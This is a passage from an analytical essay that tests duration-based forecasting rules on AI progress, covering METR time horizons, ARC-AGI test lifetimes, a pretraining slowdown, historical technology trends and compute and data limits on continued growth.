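The 22% is correct if the exponent k is 1, since the chance of an ending within two years is then 2/9. If k is 2, the chance is 1 − (7/9)², or about 40%.

| A trend seven years old | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ending within 2 years | 22% | 40% |
| Chance of lasting 7 more years | 50% | 25% |
| Median remaining duration | 7 years | 2.9 years |
| Mean remaining duration | infinite | 7 years |

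Alexander mixes the two columns. He states the law in terms of how long a process lasts on average, which requires k = 2. He then imagines walking past a geyser at a random moment and concludes that the *median* wait should equal the time since its last eruption, which requires k = 1. He uses "on average" again for the seven years, but his 22% comes from k = 1. He could fix the mistake by saying that the trend has an even chance of lasting another seven years.

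The start date is harder to fix. Alexander says the median wait before a trend changes shape should equal the time since it last changed, and AI progress has changed pace since 2019. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of posts begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist looked at the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. The best score began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced models trained to reason at length. Anthropic's models had a similar jump in late 2025.

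If the trend began in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first of these reasoning models, it was only 20 months old when Alexander wrote. The basic rule then gives a 55% chance of another change within two years. But both recent changes were accelerations, so even if the 55% is right, it isn't the chance of a plateau.

### A plateau forecast from early 2026

Alexander's favorite example of a premature plateau forecast concerns a measure designed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has each AI model attempt the same tasks, typically eight times each. It then fits a curve to the model's success rate, as METR (2026) explains:

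chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, σ is the function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The model has a 50% chance of completing a task when t equals h, so h is called its time horizon. In March 2025, METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

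In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) disputed that the growth was exponential. They fitted a sigmoid to the horizons of 15 leading models released up to November 2025. A sigmoid grows fastest at its inflection point and levels off at twice its height there. Their fit put the inflection point at June 6, 2025. METR had measured a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, so the curve implied a ceiling of only a few hours.

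They fitted a second model, in which a system's ability is the product of its basic ability and its reasoning ability, each following its own sigmoid. The inflection points were November 2024 for basic ability and June 2026 for reasoning. This model's forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 3, 2026, and then flattened.

The simple sigmoid failed almost at once. METR had already measured about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't among the 15 models. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Opus 4.5's successor, Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain (95% interval 5.3 to 66 hours) because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model properly.

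Part of the problem was that Ge and colleagues minimized the squared error in the horizon itself, whereas METR used its logarithm. Without the logarithm, an error of half an hour counts equally whether the horizon is one minute or three hours. The last few models therefore largely determine the fit, and years of earlier exponential growth hardly affect it. The sigmoid had a much smaller squared error than METR's curve, 27 against 340, but only the sigmoid was fitted to minimize that error. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair.

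The Wharton paper's weaker claim holds up better. Its stated aim was to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to make a rigorous forecast of its own. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* supports this claim, finding that four reasonable models fitted the data about equally well but gave very different forecasts. The title of the Wharton paper's conference version, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, makes a stronger claim that is harder to defend.

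### METR's figures for November 2026

By November, there was also evidence against the second Wharton model. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. Publicly available models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. If reasoning ability had begun to level off in June, the doubling time should have been lengthening.

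The doubling time of AI time horizons had been getting shorter for years. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's latest figure is about 110 days.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. Including failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR may also have hired stronger people for the harder tasks, a bias that remains untested.

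How long the trend lasts also depends on which tasks count. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies. The internal data are closer to ordinary work than METR's tasks are, but they cover only a few months and show slower growth rather than a plateau.

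### Two forecasts that can't both be right

Alexander uses the age of the trend to argue that progress will probably continue. A skeptic can use the same rule to argue that AI probably won't soon be able to do what it can't do today.

The trend, defined as METR's horizon doubling at least every seven months, has roughly held since OpenAI released GPT-2 in February 2019, so it was 94 months old in December 2026. Throughout that time, no model could complete half of the software tasks that take a person a month, or about 160 working hours. A horizon that starts at 27 hours and doubles every seven months will pass 160 hours in 18 months.

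The basic rule gives the trend an 84% chance (94/112) of lasting 18 more months, and gives month-long tasks the same chance of staying out of reach for that time. Only one of these can happen, yet their chances add up to 168%. If a skeptic dates the second condition from the start of AI research in 1956, its chance rises to 98%.

In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander himself applies the rule to an unsolved problem. He considers the view that AGI will require an invention as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, so he expects the next such invention in about nine years, with a 25% chance that it comes within three. He treats these as upper limits on the wait because the number of AI researchers is growing. This adjustment is reasonable, but it uses knowledge about what causes inventions,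 so the forecast no longer treats the process entirely as a black box.

The choice of condition therefore determines the forecast, and age is no guide to that choice. The forecaster's best way to choose is to ask which condition depends on the other. Month-long tasks become possible because models improve, so it makes sense to forecast the improvement first and use it to estimate when models will be able to do the tasks. That favors relying on the trend, provided success on long tasks follows from what METR measures. The link is weaker for tasks that require judgment, such as designing a useful test, and for those the long record of failure should count for more.

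Partial progress could also help forecasts. A test counts as "unsolved" whether models solve none of it or four fifths of it. The record of past tests can show whether a rising score gives enough warning that a test will soon be solved.

### How long the ARC-AGI tests lasted

The ARC-AGI tests are puzzles that are fairly easy for people but have been hard for AI systems. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first test in November 2019. ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, has recorded how quickly AI systems caught up.

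| Test | Published | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 87.5% (o3, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Under 1% (all leading models, March 2026) | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |

If a test counts as solved when a model scores at least 85%, ARC-AGI-1 lasted 61 months, ARC-AGI-2 at most 20 and ARC-AGI-3 eight. The next table gives the basic rule's forecasts at two dates for each test, treating November 2026 as the month ARC-AGI-2 was solved.

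| Test | Date of forecast | Age | Median end date | Chance of ending by the actual date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2020 | 12 months | November 2021 | 80% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | June 2024 | 55 months | January 2029 | 10% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | 2 months | July 2025 | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2025 | 8 months | July 2026 | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | May 2026 | 2 months | July 2026 | 75% |
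| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | 6 months | March 2027 | 25% |

The last column is the share of the test's life still to come, as it was for Anthropic's promise, so it can't show whether the rule is calibrated. The median dates are more informative. They were too early when each test was new and too late when it was about to be beaten. In June 2024 the rule gave ARC-AGI-1 an even chance of lasting until 2029, but the test lasted six more months.

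Using ARC-AGI-1's 61-month life as a pseudo-age for ARC-AGI-3 would have made the forecast worse, giving the new test only a 12% chance of being beaten within eight months. Low scores were also little help in predicting rapid progress. Models took four years to reach 5% on ARC-AGI-1, then less than one more year to pass 85%.

Giving each ending a date also makes it look clearer than it is. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% using far more computation than the public leaderboard allowed, and 75.7% within the limit. GPT-6.2 Astra got its perfect score on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup it scored 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, so ARC-AGI-3 is still unsolved by that stricter test.

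Larger records show the same pattern of long waits and sudden gains. Facebook researchers noted when they launched the testing platform Dynabench in 2020 that AI had taken about 18 years to match people at reading handwritten digits in the MNIST test, six years on the ImageNet picture test and one year on GLUE, a test of language understanding. In 2022, Ott and colleagues looked beyond such famous examples to 3,765 tests. They found that many quickly approached their maximum scores, and that gains often came in bursts nobody had foreseen.

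Test designers help keep lifetimes short by looking for tasks that today's models fail but that seem solvable, since a test that every model will fail for decades can't measure progress. A test's publication date is also a poor guide to when the inability began. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November 2026 that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. The basic rule gives a 95% chance that some model will meet that standard by the end of 2027 if we count from the report, which was 19 days old on December 6, but a 12% chance if we count from GPT-2.

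### Booms, winters and stalls

AI has had two well-known slumps, called AI winters, when funding and interest collapsed. Historians usually date them from about 1974 to 1980 and from about 1987 to 1993. The boom before the second winter, built on programs that encoded experts' knowledge as rules, was about seven years old in 1987. Alexander gave the same age for the current trend, so under the basic rule, the boom would have had the same 78% chance of lasting two more years.

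One such failure is unsurprising, because the forecast should be wrong 22% of the time. The AI winters are also a poor guide to capability, because funding can collapse while machines keep improving. Chess programs got steadily stronger through the second winter, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997.

A more recent scare was about pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. In late 2024, news reports said that OpenAI's next model was improving less than expected, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company, told a conference that pretraining as we know it would end. If the stall began with GPT-4 in March 2023, it was 20 months old in November 2024. By the basic rule, it had an even chance of lasting at least another 20 months, past July 2026.

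*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyzes OpenAI's measurements of how well 13 of its models predicted code that they hadn't seen in training. The measurements are in log-perplexity, which falls as a model assigns higher probability to the text that comes next. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast.

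Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes these data as proof that there was never a plateau. That is right if a plateau means no improvement, but there were years of slower progress. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of research at once. If so, the recent pace may reflect catching up and may soon slow. The fast period in Cotra and Denain's plot was only about ten months old in December 2026, which is too short to rule this out.

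Overall capability kept rising throughout the slow period. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage that pretraining loss doesn't measure. A forecaster in 2024 would therefore have been wrong to infer from the slowdown in pretraining that AI progress as a whole had slowed.

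### How long technology trends persist

Moore's law originally described growth in the number of components on a computer chip. In 1965, Gordon Moore projected the trend ten years ahead, and it continued for decades longer, though with a longer doubling time. Processor clock speeds had also been rising for more than thirty years, but they stopped around 2005 because faster chips gave off too much heat. Applied a year earlier, the basic rule would have implied a better than 90% chance that clock speeds would keep rising for two more years.

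The economists and physicists who study such trends usually ask how far they will drift rather than when they will end. Farmer and Lafond tested this approach in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016), using cost records for 53 technologies. They modeled the logarithm of each cost as a random walk with a steady downward drift. They then pretended to stand at many points in the past, forecast the costs that followed, and compared their errors with what the model predicted. In its simplest form, the variance of the error for a forecast τ years ahead, based on m years of data, is proportional to

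τ + τ²/m

In Farmer and Lafond's formula, errors in forecasting a technology's progress come from random shocks that accumulate over time and from uncertainty about the true rate of improvement. That uncertainty shrinks as the record gets longer. With seven years of data, the typical error seven years ahead is 2.3 times the error two years ahead. Farmer and Lafond found that the formula described the actual errors well across technologies.

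This gives some support to Alexander's intuition. A longer record justifies looking further ahead because it gives a better estimate of the rate. But the model assumes that the drift never stops, so it can't be used to estimate the chance of a plateau. Technologies that stopped improving early may also be missing from any such collection, since people have less reason to keep recording their costs.

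The airspeed record, one of Alexander's examples, shows how a long trend can stop. Each generation of engines, from propellers to jets, improved until it neared its limits, and then a better design took over. The record last jumped in 1976, to about 3,500 km/h, when the trend was around seventy years old, and it has stood for the fifty years since. Engineers could have gone faster, but no government wanted to pay for it.

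### The case for a coming plateau

The airspeed case is close to what Ge and colleagues fear for AI. They prove that if ability is the product of several technologies that each follow a sigmoid, and new ones arrive at regular intervals, growth looks roughly exponential until the last one matures. Past progress shows how many breakthroughs have arrived, but not whether another is coming. Alexander expects companies to find a new paradigm within months if scaling stops working, because many proposals already exist. He may be right, but existing proposals don't guarantee a new paradigm, since there were also proposals for faster aircraft in 1976.

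A forecaster can estimate roughly when limited funds will slow the growth of spending on AI. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computation is growing fourfold a year. At that rate, annual spending of $10 billion would reach $640 billion after three years and $10 trillion after five, about a third of US annual output. Growth has to slow well before then, however long the trend has lasted.

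The supply of chips sets another limit. If computation for the largest training runs grows fivefold a year and the world's supply of AI computing power grows 2.5-fold, the share used by the largest run doubles every year. That share would reach 100% in a little over four years if it is 5% today, and in eleven years if it is 0.05%. A forecast based only on the trend's age would be the same in both cases.

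Data could run short as well. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that language models would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. So far, companies have got around this with reinforcement learning and model-generated text. These methods work best where a computer can check the answer, which may be why models do much better on METR's software tasks than on designing tests.

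Slower growth in these inputs needn't mean a plateau. If capability rises with the logarithm of computation, cutting computation's annual growth from fivefold to 2.5-fold would slow capability growth by 43%. Better algorithms might make up the difference, especially if AI systems help to find them. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with no bottleneck in sight. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check this finding.

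Davidson's 2021 forecasts for AGI relied on reference classes, but he now draws on this evidence instead. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks the doubling rules out the view that a shortage of computation would stop AI from speeding up research at all. He still considers it plausible that computation will become a bottleneck later, since some algorithms may be discoverable, or may work, only at larger scales.

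*METR Time Horizons*, written when the horizon was growing about tenfold a year, forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable fraction of compute spending and could no longer grow so quickly. METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold a year, so the slowdown hasn't come yet.

The table compares the basic rule with a forecast that takes these limits into account, again for the trend of METR's horizon doubling at least every seven months. The second forecast assumes a hazard, estimated by judgment, of 0.1 a year until the end of 2027 and 0.3 a year afterwards, as money and chips become harder to find.

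| | Basic rule | Rising hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Trend lasts to end of 2028 | 79% | 66% |
| Trend lasts to end of 2030 | 66% | 36% |
| Median end date | October 2034 | December 2029 |

Under both forecasts, progress will probably continue for the next two years, but the forecasts differ for the 2030s. Even if the trend ended in 2029, that could be too late to prevent AI from transforming the world. If the horizon doubled every seven months from November 2026, it would have grown at least thirtyfold by then. Ord's own forecast, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, allows for both possibilities. His 80% range for AI powerful enough to take over the world if misaligned, and to double the rate of scientific progress, is 3 to 100 years, with a median of 2038.
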